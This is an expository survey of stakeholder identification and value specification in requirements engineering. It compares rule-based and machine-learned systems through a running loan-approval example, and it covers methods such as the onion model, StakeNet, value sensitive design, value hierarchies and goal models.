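# Stakeholder identification and value specification in designing machine-learning systems

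## Stakeholders, values and learned behaviour

In stakeholder identification, designers work out whom a system will affect and who can affect it. They then find out what matters to those people (value identification) and decide what the system has to do about it (value specification). All three steps feed into requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for. The methods developed around conventional software, whose behaviour programmers write as explicit rules. A learned system gets most of its behaviour from fitting a model to data, and researchers disagree about how much of the older practice still applies.

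### Stakeholders

The term "stakeholder" came to software from business strategy. Freeman and Reed (1983), in *Stockholders and Stakeholders*, trace it to a 1963 memorandum at the Stanford Research Institute, which used it for the groups without whose support an organisation would cease to exist. These groups included shareowners, employees and "society". Freeman and Reed thought this too vague to be useful (a category as broad as "society" gives a manager little to act on) and also too exclusive, so they proposed two definitions to replace it.

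In the narrow sense, a stakeholder is an identifiable group or individual on whom the organisation depends for its survival, such as employees, certain suppliers or a key government agency. The wide sense includes anyone who can affect whether the organisation meets its objectives or who is affected by its pursuit of them, including competitors and protest groups. *Strategic Management* (Freeman, 1984), the book that made the term famous, uses the wide sense, defining a stakeholder as "any group or individual who can affect, or is affected by" what a corporation sets out to achieve.

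The motive was strategic. Many executives resisted counting hostile groups as stakeholders, and Freeman and Reed replied that a plan that ignores such groups can fail because of them. The definition does not give stakeholders a say in decisions. Freeman and Reed wrote that they had not seen enough cases of companies inviting stakeholders into decisions to recommend it without qualification.

Requirements engineers adopted the term "stakeholder" in the 1990s, when "client", "customer" and "user" had come to seem too specific, according to *Stakeholders in Requirements Engineering* (Glinz and Wieringa, 2007). The paper defines a stakeholder as any person or organisation that influences a system's requirements or is affected by the system. This includes "negative stakeholders", the people a system harms. Glinz and Wieringa put identifying stakeholders before every other activity, because a team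 cannot ask what people need until it knows which people to ask.

The two halves of the definition can pick out very different people. A banking regulator can greatly affect a loan system but will never be refused a loan by it, while a refused applicant is affected by the system but has little power over it. "Affected party" is a useful name for anyone whom the system's behaviour affects, whatever power that person has over it.

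Value sensitive design, a method for bringing human values into the design of technology, also distinguishes direct from indirect stakeholders. The Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design* describes direct stakeholders as people who interact with the technology or its output, and indirect stakeholders as people who are affected by it without interacting with it. The words "or its output" blur the distinction in some cases, since an applicant who opens a refusal letter has arguably interacted with the output. It is clearer to define direct stakeholders as people who use or operate the system, like the bank clerk who types in an application, and indirect stakeholders as people who are affected by the system but don't use it. An applicant who deals only with the clerk is then an indirect stakeholder, although the decision matters far more to her than to the clerk.

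### Values

"Value" is used here as *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) uses it, to mean what a person or group considers "important in life" rather than what something is worth in money. Privacy, fairness and autonomy are standard examples.

Value identification means finding out which values matter for a particular system in its setting. At a bank, interviews might reveal fairness, privacy and the wish not to be pushed into debt. These are too general for a programmer to use. Value specification means deciding what each value means in the setting, how the values rank when they compete, and what the system must do to respect them. For example, fairness could mean treating two applicants with the same finances alike, or approving similar shares of applicants from different neighbourhoods. Specification also includes deciding whether fairness outweighs privacy if checking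 for fairness means collecting data on ethnicity. The result should be a set of requirements, which are conditions that stakeholders want to hold in the world once the system is in use.

### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

A requirement concerns the world, but software has no direct access to the world and only receives and produces data. The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson built the standard account of requirements on this gap in their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines the paper's two basic terms. The environment is the part of the real world relevant to the project, and the machine is the computer-based device that the project will build and connect to it. Zave's own summary is that the environment is "the only thing" where requirements are concerned.

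The account then separates three kinds of statement, which Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, set out as follows. Domain assumptions, D, describe how the environment behaves regardless of the machine. Requirements, R, describe what stakeholders want to be true with the machine in place. The specification, S, prescribes what the machine must do. When the engineering has gone well, the three stand in this relation:

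D, S ⊨ R

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". The requirements are met in any situation where the assumptions D hold and the machine does what the specification prescribes. A machine can therefore follow its specification exactly and still let its stakeholders down because D is false.

*Gathering Requirements* (Kästner, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on building products with machine learning, describes the crash of Lufthansa Flight 2904, which overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. Thrust reversers slow a plane after landing but are extremely dangerous in the air, so the software blocked them unless each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. In heavy rain the wheels aquaplaned, and the wind kept the load off one landing gear. For several seconds neither condition held, and the pilot could not engage the reversers. The software satisfied its specification,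 S, but D, the assumption that a plane on the ground always meets one of the two conditions, was wrong. Kästner argues that engineers focus mostly on coding mistakes, although wrong assumptions are the more pressing problem in nearly every discussion of safety or fairness.

### A loan system with written rules

An imaginary bank lends to households. Its credit committee writes three rules for approving an application: the applicant's yearly income must be at least four times the yearly repayments, she must have held a job for twelve months, and she must have missed no payment in the past two years. Programmers turn the rules into code.

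All three parts of the relation are easy to identify. The requirement, R, is that people who receive loans can repay them and that the bank does not turn away people who could. The specification, S, is the three rules. The domain assumptions, D, include the assumption that payslips are genuine and the less reliable one that a year in a job helps predict next year's income. The committee decides how the system should behave, and the programmers depart from its rules only by mistake. An applicant can find out which rule she failed. If a charity for seasonal workers objects to the twelve-month rule, it can challenge the rule's wording, and the committee has the power to change it.

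### A loan system that learns

Suppose the bank trains a model on its past borrowers. Each past loan becomes one example, with inputs such as income, existing debts and length of employment. Each example also has a target label, which is the recorded quantity that the model is trained to predict. Here the label is whether the borrower repaid in full. A target label often stands in for something people care about but nobody recorded, so choosing it is a value judgement.

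A simple model multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability of repayment, p, between 0 and 1. At the start the weights are arbitrary and the predictions useless. Training improves the predictions using an objective, a formula that measures how far they are from the labels. One common objective assigns a penalty of −ln(p) for a borrower who repaid and −ln(1 − p) for one who did not. If the model predicted a 0.9 probability of repayment, the penalty is about 0.11 if the borrower repaid and about 2.30 if she defaulted. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty over all the examples, and repeats this until the average stops falling by much. Larger models, with millions or billions of weights, are trained in much the same way. After training, developers test the model on examples they held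 back.

The model outputs a probability of repayment, p, and the bank uses a threshold to turn it into a yes or a no. Suppose the bank earns 1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses 9,000 on a default. It breaks even where 1,000 × p equals 9,000 × (1 − p), which is at p = 0.9, so a bank that considers only its own profit approves applicants above 0.9 and refuses the rest. Someone who also counted the harm of refusing a creditworthy applicant would set the threshold lower, while someone worried about what default does to a family might set it higher.

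The data scientists choose the records, the inputs, the label and the objective, and a manager probably chooses the threshold, but none of them decides how much a year of employment should count. The model learns that from the records, which reflect how past borrowers behaved and which applicants loan officers approved years ago. The past borrowers are data subjects, people whose data went into training. Today's applicant is a decision subject, a person whose case the output helps to decide. Most of the data subjects don't know the model exists, but they are stakeholders in Freeman's wide sense on two grounds, because the bank's use of their records may affect them and because their repayments shape the model.

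### What changes in the relation

Nobody writes S out in full. The bank can specify that the model must return a probability within a second, or reach a given accuracy on held-back examples, but it cannot write down which probability each possible applicant should get. If it could, it would not need a model. The trained weights determine exactly what the system does, but nobody wrote them as a statement of what it should do. *From Models to Systems*, another chapter of Kästner's textbook, concludes that fitting a function to observations instead of writing a specification makes mistakes unavoidable, and that it may not always be possible to say what a mistake is. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 0.85 chance of repaying, the bank refuses her, and she would have repaid. The prediction may still have been reasonable. Whether the refusal was a mistake depends on what the system was supposed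 to do, which nobody fully specified.

The objective is written down, but it cannot reliably fill this gap, because a model can get better by its objective while the system gets no better at its purpose. The same chapter reports that at the travel site Booking.com, more accurate models of customers' preferences did not reliably increase hotel room sales, and some reduced them. The team guessed that the suggestions had become so accurate that they were creepy.

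D also changes, because part of it is now hidden in the data. Kästner's running example is a smartwatch that detects when an elderly wearer falls. If the training data came from one network of senior homes, the developers have assumed that falls elsewhere look the same to the sensors, which plush carpet at home may make false. If embarrassed wearers tell the watch that they did not fall, and developers train the next version on those answers, they have assumed that the answers are honest. The system depends on such assumptions even if nobody states them, and the loan model depends on several. Its records show repayment only for people the bank once approved, so using it on everyone who applies assumes that the people refused in the past did not differ in any way that matters.

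Bennaceur and colleagues express the same diagnosis in the relation's notation, saying that for learned systems S is often underspecified and D is often implicit or only partly understood. They tested this on a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians, varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. The car failed to brake in some scenarios with children, who appear small to the detector, in some where the pedestrian crossed from left to right, and in some with bad weather. A developer who wrote "detect pedestrians" would probably not think to specify the direction of crossing. The test shows that an assumption can go unnoticed until someone searches for a case where it fails. Because it simulated a deliberately simple system, it provides little evidence of how often real cars fail in this way.

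Learned systems differ from conventional software in degree. Written specifications are rarely complete either, and the Warsaw software contained a hidden assumption even though none of it was learned. Learned systems also contain ordinary code. In the braking example, only the pedestrian detector is learned, and programmers wrote the rule that applies the brakes. The bank could likewise add a written rule requiring a person to review every refusal.

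### The question in dispute

In *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, a keynote talk to requirements researchers, Horkoff (2022) asked whether the field's concepts and methods apply to machine learning unchanged, with adjustments or extensions, or not at all. The same question arises for methods of identifying stakeholders and specifying values. The older methods produce a written requirement that someone then implements, but in the learned loan system it is hard to say where a requirement about fairness would go.

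There are four main answers. One is that the older methods carry over with some additions. Kästner comes close to this view, writing that machine learning "does not change much" for requirements engineering overall. Other researchers hold that learning from data breaks the methods, because whose values count now depends on choices about the data and the target label, which a requirements document does not cover. A third group would train the system directly on people's judgements, so that it learns their values from examples as it learns everything else. Others think the real question is who has the power to decide what gets built, rather than which methods to use.

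## How stakeholders are found for conventional software

A designer who knows the definition of a stakeholder still needs a way to find them. By the late 1990s, requirements engineers had many lists of typical stakeholders but little advice on using them to identify the people around a particular system. Sharp, Finkelstein and Galal (1999), in *Stakeholder identification in the requirements engineering process*, pointed out this gap and proposed a search procedure. Later researchers offered a chart of roles to fill in and a method that leaves much of the searching to the stakeholders themselves. Management research contributed a way of ranking the people found.

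### Working outward from a baseline

Sharp and her colleagues proposed a procedure that starts from four baseline groups: users, developers, legislators (people who set rules the system must follow) and decision-makers. The analyst lists the specific roles in each group and looks for three kinds of neighbour around each role. Suppliers provide the role with information or do work it depends on. Clients receive or inspect what the role produces. Satellites deal with the role in some other way. The analyst then repeats the search around each neighbour.

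At the imaginary bank with the three written lending rules, the clerk who types in applications is a user. Her suppliers include the applicants, who bring payslips, and the employers who issue them. Her clients include the team that pays out the money and the applicants, who also receive the decision. The trainer who taught her the software is a satellite. A second round, starting from the employer, leads to a payroll company. If that company prints the wrong starting date on a payslip, a good borrower can fail the twelve-month rule, so the company arguably belongs on the list, though its electricity supplier presumably doesn't. The analyst has to judge where to stop between the two.

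In practice, an analyst follows these links by asking people. *A Taxonomy of Stakeholders* (Alexander, 2005) describes a chain of interviews that starts with a first contact, who might typically be the project's sponsor, and continues with the people each interviewee suggests. The chain ends when no new names come up or the new ones are irrelevant. Alexander considers asking for names an almost obvious good practice but warns that the method can be slow and will probably reveal "only the stakeholders that everybody knows already". For example, a sponsor who has never thought about seasonal workers may recommend colleagues who haven't either.

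### Roles arranged in rings

Alexander's remedy is a template, the onion model, which prompts the analyst to consider roles that nobody has mentioned. The product sits at the centre with three rings around it. The first ring, "our system", adds the people who operate the product and keep it running. The "containing system" adds those who benefit from its results, and the "wider environment" adds everyone else with a stake. Each ring has slots, which are kinds of role to expect in most projects, such as "normal operator" or "regulator". The analyst fills each slot with the project's own roles. In an aircraft project, for example, the pilot and the flight engineer both go into the "normal operator" slot.

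A stakeholder's distance from the centre does not indicate how important they are. Alexander describes a British railway resignalling project that the conservation body English Heritage stopped the day before launch because it would have meant demolishing a Victorian viaduct. An analyst who interviewed only signallers and drivers would have been unlikely to learn of English Heritage's interest in the project.

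An empty slot may mean that the team has forgotten someone, although some slots should be empty (a distress flare, for example, has no maintainers). Several roles in one slot can indicate conflict, for instance when two departments both believe that they control the project. Alexander used the slots to check the stakeholder list in Volere, a requirements template. The list has 37 roles, but 25 of them are developers or consultants of some sort, and none is a financial beneficiary or responsible for a neighbouring system that exchanges data with the product.

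### A stakeholder map of the loan software

The onion model gives the following map for the bank's rule-based software.

| Ring | Slot | Who fills it at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Our system | Normal operator | Clerks who type in applications |
| | Maintenance operator | Technicians who run the bank's computers |
| | Operational support | Help desk staff and trainers |
| Containing system | Functional beneficiary | The lending department; applicants who get a suitable loan |
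| | Responsible for an interfacing system | The manager of the payment records that the software consults |
| | Purchaser | The head of lending, who commissions the software |
| | Product champion | The director who secures the budget |
| Wider environment | Negative stakeholder | Creditworthy applicants whom the rules refuse; fraudsters with forged payslips |
| | Regulator | The financial regulator |
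| | Financial beneficiary | Shareholders |
| | Political beneficiary | An executive whose standing rises if the project succeeds |
| | Developer | Programmers and testers |
| | Consultant | An outside lawyer who advises on lending law |

Only the people in the first ring are clearly direct stakeholders. Applicants appear twice because the same software benefits some of them and harms others. Fraudsters share a slot with the people wrongly refused because Alexander's "negative stakeholder" covers both those a product could harm and those who might try to harm it. A team would treat these two groups very differently, consulting the refused applicants and defending against the fraudsters.

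The map suggests some requirements. The fraudsters threaten the domain assumption that payslips are genuine, so the bank may want clerks to confirm employment by telephone. The manager of the payment records knows how often they are wrong, which matters to an applicant refused because the records wrongly show a missed payment. Borrowers' families have no slot, although the repayments affect them too. An analyst would have to think of them unprompted or add a slot.

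Finding a role is easier than finding someone who can speak for it. The bank can't interview next year's applicants, so it may turn to the charity for seasonal workers instead. Alexander calls such a stand-in a surrogate. A surrogate can offer only statements of the form "this role believes that that role wants this result", which Alexander compares to hearsay evidence in court. Sometimes even hearsay is unavailable, as when today's soldiers help to define equipment for an army 25 years from now. Surrogates are still hard to avoid, since requirements engineers are surrogates themselves whenever they write down what other people want.

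### Ranking the people found

Even a small system can have more stakeholders than a team has time to consult. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023), a general guide to the subject, advises analysts to choose a representative sample according to people's roles, their stake in the system and what they know, a choice that involves deciding who matters more.

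The best-known scheme for this is in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997). The paper defines salience as the degree to which managers give priority to a stakeholder's claims, and derives it from power, legitimacy and urgency. Power is the ability to make the organisation do something it would not otherwise do. A claim is legitimate if others see it as proper, and urgent if it is important to the person making it and cannot wait. A stakeholder must have at least one of these attributes, and the possible combinations give seven classes.

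| Attributes | Class | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Dormant | A newspaper that could embarrass the bank but has no interest in its software |
| Legitimacy | Discretionary | University researchers who would like to study the lending rules |
| Urgency | Demanding | A caller who complains every day about another bank's loan |
| Power and legitimacy | Dominant | The regulator in an ordinary year |
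| Power and urgency | Dangerous | A hacker who threatens to publish applicants' data |
| Legitimacy and urgency | Dependent | A seasonal worker who needs a loan now and fails the twelve-month rule |
| All three | Definitive | The regulator once it has set the bank a deadline |

The more attributes a stakeholder has, the more attention managers are expected to give them. A stakeholder's class can also change. The seasonal worker lacks only power, and she can gain some if the newspaper or the regulator takes up her case.

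This theory describes what managers notice and does not explain how to find stakeholders. A software team that uses it to decide whom to consult is putting it to a different use, and critics object that ranking by power favours the powerful. Glinz and Wieringa propose ranking roles by how much neglecting them would harm the project or system. A role is critical if neglecting it might kill the project or make the system useless, major if neglect would do the system significant harm, and minor if the effect would be marginal. The seasonal worker could easily be ranked as minor, since the software will run well without her.

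Some methods use a ranking of stakeholders to calculate which requirements to select. *A Novel Approach in Calculating Stakeholder priority in Requirements Elicitation* (2018) describes a model that weights each stakeholder from 1 to 5 by importance in the company. An applicant has no position in the company, so it is unclear what weight they would get. The same paper cites a survey of 32 models for selecting requirements, only 55% of which took stakeholders' influence into account.

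### StakeNet

*StakeNet* (Lim, Quercia and Finkelstein, 2010) combines finding stakeholders with ranking them. An analyst identifies some stakeholders and asks them to recommend other people and roles, then asks the people recommended to do the same, and so on. The analyst draws the answers as a network, with people as nodes and recommendations as links. Measures from social network analysis turn the links into a ranking, so the order depends more on what many people said and less on the analyst's own opinion.

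The simplest measure, in-degree, counts how many people recommended someone. Betweenness counts how many of the shortest paths between other people run through a given person, which picks out those who connect otherwise separate groups. PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, gives more weight to a recommendation from somebody who is highly ranked. Its usual form is:

PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(j)/L(j)

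N is the number of people in the network, and the sum covers every person j who recommends person i. L(j) is the number of people j recommends, so j's influence is split among them. The constant d is usually 0.85.

Suppose five people at the bank answer. The clerk, the trainer and the compliance officer each recommend only the head of lending. The call-centre manager recommends the head of lending and the trainer. The head of lending recommends the compliance officer. The trainer and the compliance officer tie on in-degree, with one recommendation each. PageRank gives the compliance officer about 0.43 and the trainer about 0.04, because the compliance officer's recommendation comes from the person everyone else recommends. Whether this result is sensible depends on how well the head of lending judges who matters.

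Lim and her colleagues tested the method on a University College London project that had merged several access systems, including those of the library and the fitness centre, into a single card. The system had 30,000 users, and the researchers surveyed and interviewed 68 stakeholders. *Prioritizing project stakeholders using social network metrics* (2013), a Shape of Code blog post that reanalyses the published data, explains that the university had introduced the card in 2007, two years before the study began. Lim could therefore use the complete project documents and interviews with those involved to reconstruct a "ground truth", which was meant to list every stakeholder from the start of the project until after the launch, in order of priority. The list contained 85 people.

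The search began with 22 names and 28 roles. Four rounds of recommendations brought in 61 responses, together containing 127 names and 70 roles. In a second version, respondents scored people on a prepared list of 50 names and could suggest others. Lim had added some irrelevant university staff to the list as noise. This version produced 76 names and 39 roles.

Recall is the share of the true list that a method finds. Lim and her colleagues report "high recall" for both stakeholders and roles. They also report that StakeNet uncovered a critical role the project had overlooked, and that the oversight significantly affected the project's success. This last finding is the most persuasive part of the test, because it concerns a mistake that harmed a real project. High recall alone is less impressive, since a method can achieve it by naming many people. StakeNet named 127 people and the true list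 had 85, so at least 42 of its names, a third, were not on the true list. A team worried about forgetting someone may find that many extra names acceptable.

The rankings were moderately good. Shape of Code compared the order of roles in the true list with the order that each measure produced, using a correlation that equals 1 when two orders agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. In the open search, PageRank reached 0.60 and betweenness 0.63. With the prepared list, PageRank reached 0.71 and betweenness 0.51. The margins of error were about 0.2 either way, too wide to show which measure is best. The comparison also left out any role that appeared on only one of the two lists, so the correlations do not account for missed roles. The true order is not necessarily the right one either, because, as Shape of Code points out, the project might have gone just as well with different priorities.

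There are two further reasons for caution. First, people made their recommendations after the system had been running for some time, when it was easier to see who had mattered than it would be at the start of a project. Second, the true list came from the project's own documents and staff, so anyone whom neither the university nor its employees thought of would be missing from both the list and the recommendations, and recall would not fall. Shape of Code mentions a criminal who wants to know how easy the card is to get around, an interested party whom colleagues are unlikely to nominate.

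### How well teams do it

In *A systematic literature review of stakeholder identification methods in requirements elicitation*, Pacheco and Garcia (2012) reviewed 47 studies published between 1993 and 2011, selected from more than 980 references. They write that stakeholder identification is "poorly achieved in software projects" and suggest that this is partly because teams wrongly treat the task as self-evident and count only the direct users, the client and the developers. Teams may also skip the task and rely on whatever sources of information are easiest to reach, which avoids some disagreement in the short term.

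Both reasons are plausible, but the review does not show how common the problem is. Pacheco and Garcia cite textbooks and a process standard for the claim, and they give no figure for the share of projects that get identification wrong. Only two of the 47 studies helped to answer their question about how bad identification affects the quality of requirements. They argue mostly from definitions that wrongly including a person adds requirements that match no real need, and that leaving a person out makes the requirements incomplete.

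The review's findings about the methods are better supported. Of the 40 studies that described how to identify stakeholders, six only listed possible ones, 23 looked at how stakeholders interact and 11 included some assessment of them. Most of the 47 studies in the review had not been validated, so Pacheco and Garcia could not say what effect the methods had. They also found that the main industry standards and guides recognise different types of stakeholder without explaining how to find the whole set for a project. Sharp and her colleagues had made much the same complaint thirteen years earlier.

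Pacheco and Garcia's advice includes assigning roles to stakeholders based on their skills, behaviour in groups and personality tests. A project manager might do this with colleagues, but hardly with people who were refused loans. The advice makes sense if "stakeholders" means the people who take part in the project, a much smaller group than the people the system affects.

Recent practice can be just as inward-looking. *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (2026) describes the modernisation of an old validation and calculation system. The researchers combined Pacheco and Garcia's practices with three ready-made categories (functional-beneficiary, technical and commercial). They then searched the team's organisational structure and selected 14 stakeholders by their current responsibilities. This may well be the right list for an internal tool. At the bank, the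 same procedure would identify the clerks and the head of lending but no applicants.

### What the methods take for granted

All of these methods assume a project with clear boundaries. The onion model needs a product at its centre, and StakeNet's first round needs a project for people to be stakeholders in. Even some conventional software doesn't fit this assumption well. *A comprehensive approach to identifying key stakeholders in complicated software ecosystems* (Lewellen, 2021) studies platforms on which other companies build their own products, such as Microsoft's software for managing customer relations. Such a platform can have thousands of direct customers and hundreds of partners. If its interfaces are open, outsiders can connect their software to it without telling the platform's makers, who then have stakeholders they don't know about.

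The methods also rely on someone knowing what the software will be used for and roughly what it will do. Written rules make this much easier to know. An analyst at the bank can read the twelve-month rule and work out that it will exclude seasonal workers, recent graduates, and parents who have just gone back to work, even if none of them comes forward and no colleague remembers them. The analyst can do the same with the other two rules before the programmers have written any code.

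Stakeholders can recommend only people they know of. University staff who share a building and a card system often know of one another, so the access-card project was a favourable test in that respect. Applicants to a bank mostly don't know each other, and the clerk can't name the ones who haven't applied yet. An analyst can ask for roles as well as names, as StakeNet does, or get suggestions from a language model, as some newer versions do, but still has to find a person who fits each role.

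The analyst eventually has to stop adding to the list. Sharp's procedure ends when the new names stop being relevant, and the access-card search ended after four rounds, but neither stopping point proves that the list is complete. Alexander calls completeness "unattainable" for any classification of stakeholders, because new roles could always arise, and describes the slots of the onion model as a bare minimum. Lewellen accepts that identifying everyone around a software platform is often impossible and proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that finding the "key" stakeholders is enough. In her early interviews, practitioners tended to see these as the ones with the largest financial impact or with deep expert knowledge of the platform, criteria that an ordinary loan applicant would be unlikely to meet.

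## How values are turned into requirements for conventional software

Once the bank knows whom its lending software affects, it has to find out what those people value and turn the answers into requirements. Some methods for doing this come from ethics and others from software engineering, and they produce different records of how a value became a requirement.

### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design combines three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat and revise using what they learn from the others. In conceptual investigations, they work out whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In empirical investigations, they study people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. In technical investigations, they study how an existing product supports or hinders a value, or build one that supports it better.

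Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, illustrate the method with a project on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. The project team began with the value of informed consent and drew on research ethics to define it by five criteria:

- Disclosure: people receive accurate information about the likely benefits and harms.
- Comprehension: they understand it.
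- Voluntariness: nobody controls or coerces them.
- Competence: they have the mental, emotional and physical capacity to consent.
- Agreement: they have a clear chance to accept or decline, and can withdraw later.

The team then checked two browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, against the criteria. Both had improved between 1995 and 1999, but by default they still accepted every cookie without telling the user, and neither explained the possible harms or benefits of a particular cookie. So the team redesigned a third browser, Mozilla. A sidebar showed each cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise, and users could click on a cookie to manage it. Early evaluations led the team to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who are constantly asked for consent stop reading the requests and accept or decline automatically.

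The conceptual work in this project produced a definition that designers could check a product against. The technical work produced a list of faults and then a working design, and the empirical work showed that the definition was incomplete.

Another project put live video of a public plaza on large screens in offices, as a substitute for a window. The office workers were the direct stakeholders, but people crossing the plaza appeared on the screens without knowing it. Researchers surveyed 750 of these passers-by and interviewed 30. More women than men were concerned about privacy, and men in the plaza were more concerned than men who had watched the screen. A team that consulted only the office workers would probably have underestimated these concerns.

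A value can also affect parts of a system that seem purely technical. The program UrbanSim simulates how a city would develop over twenty years or more under different policies. To answer questions from residents who cared about walkable neighbourhoods, it had to simulate walking, which requires a finer spatial scale than simulating car traffic does.

### The value hierarchy

Friedman and David Hendry's 2019 book on value sensitive design lists 17 methods, most of which help designers find stakeholders and values or think about them. Fewer help designers turn a value into a particular requirement. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, proposed the value hierarchy for this purpose in 2013.

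In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) separates conceptualisation, which clarifies what a value means in general, from specification, which translates it into norms and design requirements for one setting. He gives three conceptions of privacy: keeping information secret, controlling who receives it, and "contextual integrity", which means that information goes only where people would find it appropriate.

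At the bank, each conception of privacy leads to different software. If privacy means secrecy, the software should store as little data as possible and delete it early. If privacy means control, the software should ask the applicant's permission before it consults her payment records. If privacy means contextual integrity, the clerk should not telephone her employer to confirm that she has a job, because the call would reveal that she wants a loan. The call is a sensible defence against forged payslips, so a team that had never discussed what privacy means could easily adopt it without seeing a problem.

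The hierarchy has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is what respecting a value involves in a particular setting. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), a report on one of van de Poel's lectures, gives an example from chicken farming. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements include at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area.

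Each level of the hierarchy exists "for the sake of" the one above, as floor area does for living space and living space does for animal welfare. Designers cannot simply deduce a lower level from a higher one. A norm should be both an appropriate and a sufficient response to its value, and people can disagree about whether it is. For instance, a cage could meet the 450 cm² requirement, which is less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and still leave serious doubts about the hen's welfare. Someone at the lecture asked whether a designer who cares about hens should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel replied that the question matters morally but that his approach doesn't cover it.

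A partial hierarchy for the rule-based loan software might look like this:

| Value | Norm | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers' welfare | Do not lend people more than they can repay | Refuse if yearly income is below four times the yearly repayments |
| | Lend only to people with a dependable income | Refuse if the applicant has held her job for less than twelve months |
| Fairness, understood as treating applicants with the same finances alike | Give people with equally dependable incomes the same answer | Accept two consecutive seasons with one employer in place of twelve months in a job |
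| | Let applicants correct mistakes | State the failed rule in the refusal letter, and reopen the case if the payment records were wrong |
| Privacy, understood as contextual integrity | Keep the application from people who have no part in it | Check employment from documents, without contacting the employer |

Design requirements in this sense mostly describe the product, so they are closer to Zave and Jackson's specification, S, than to their requirements, R.

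The hierarchy is also useful from the bottom up. Suppose the charity for seasonal workers asks why the bank has its twelve-month rule. The rule exists for the sake of a dependable income, and length of employment is only a stand-in for that. A ski instructor who returns to the same resort every winter may have a dependable income and still fail the rule. The committee can therefore change the rule without giving up the norm, although it can't work out from the hierarchy whether two seasons are enough. The rule also serves the bank's profits, which a team might be tempted to leave out of the table.

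Van de Poel doesn't think every value stakeholders express belongs in the hierarchy. Some people consider it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender. This fits the usual definition of a value, but it gives nobody a reason to build software that discriminates. He wants the people involved to discuss which values there are good reasons to pursue, instead of leaving the decision to the designers or their client.

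### Goal models

Requirements engineers developed a similar structure. Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* describes goals as the objectives a system should achieve, stated at different levels of abstraction. In KAOS, a method he and his colleagues developed from the early 1990s, an analyst finds sub-goals by asking how people could achieve a goal, and higher goals by asking why they want it. Sub-goals can be jointly necessary ("and") or alternatives ("or"). The analyst keeps refining a goal until a single agent (a person, a device or a piece of software) can take responsibility for each part.

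One of the bank's goals is that borrowers can repay their loans. The analyst might refine it into two sub-goals: that the applicant's true income is in the system, and that the system approves a loan only if the recorded income is at least four times the repayments. The analyst assigns the first to the clerk and the second to the software. Meeting both achieves the goal only if incomes hold steady during the loan and a household can live on the remaining three quarters of its income. KAOS calls a goal a "requirement" only if it is assigned to the software, and an "expectation" if it is assigned to a person or device outside the software. In Zave and Jackson's notation, the software's sub-goal belongs to S, and the clerk's sub-goal and the two conditions about households belong to D.

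Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000), in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, point out that the goals and assumptions in such models are often "too ideal". Their remedy is obstacle analysis. An obstacle is a condition that would prevent a goal from being achieved, and the analyst looks for obstacles by supposing that the goal has failed and asking how. For example, the system could hold the wrong income because the payslip was forged, or because the clerk entered a monthly figure as yearly income.

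The analyst then decides how to deal with each obstacle. The bank could make typing errors less likely by warning about implausible figures, or it could give the job to a different agent by getting incomes from the tax office. If an obstacle is unavoidable, such as a borrower losing her job, the bank can reduce the damage by letting her postpone payments. The same questions might have helped the designers of the Warsaw aircraft's software. They could have asked how a plane could be on the ground without its wheels turning fast. One answer is aquaplaning, although it is easier to think of after the accident.

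Many values have no clear test of success. Goal models represent these as soft goals, which a design can support to a greater or lesser degree. Soft goals are central to i*, a modelling language that Eric Yu developed at the University of Toronto in the 1990s. An analyst using i* marks whether each option helps or hurts each soft goal. The twelve-month rule, for example, helps "few defaults" and hurts "fair to seasonal workers". The analyst also diagrams who depends on whom. A seasonal worker depends on her employer for a payslip, but the employer gains nothing from her loan and so has little reason to provide the payslip quickly.

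An analyst can draw a goal model that looks complete but contains only the bank's goals. Fairness to seasonal workers will appear in it only if somebody raises the issue.

### Value-based requirements engineering

Stakeholders often don't raise their values directly. Sarah Thew and Alistair Sutcliffe developed value-based requirements engineering after interviewing 12 analysts, most of whom regarded insight into stakeholders' values as a lucky by-product of their work. The method provides reference tables of values, motivations and emotions. Emotions serve mainly as clues to values, since someone who becomes anxious or frustrated during an interview may believe the new system threatens something they value.

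The analyst begins with a "hunch list" of values and tensions that seem likely to matter, then matches each one to an entry in the tables and asks about it in interviews. The tables list possible consequences for the software and for how to run the project. The analyst corrects the list after each round. The project ends with the hunch list, interview notes marked with the values they reveal, and requirements traceable to those notes.

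Sutcliffe applied the method to software meant to detect early signs of dementia by monitoring how older people use their computers. Workshops with 24 people and a further 13 interviews revealed strong concerns about privacy, so the team specified encryption and ruled out recording passwords or home banking. Because participants wanted to stay in control, the team also included a way to stop the recording. However, many participants said they couldn't predict how they would feel if the software warned them of possible dementia, which limits what designers can learn by asking people in advance, whichever method they use.

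Four analysts also tried the method in their own projects and kept diaries. One had expected research scientists to resist sharing details of their work but found that most were happy to. All four gave examples of changes in the requirements, or in how they ran the project, that they attributed to the method. Three found the full method time-consuming, and the most experienced analyst used little of it beyond the hunch list and the list of values. The trials are fair evidence that analysts find the method helpful. But none of them compared a project that used the method with a similar one that didn't, so they are weak evidence that it leads to better software.

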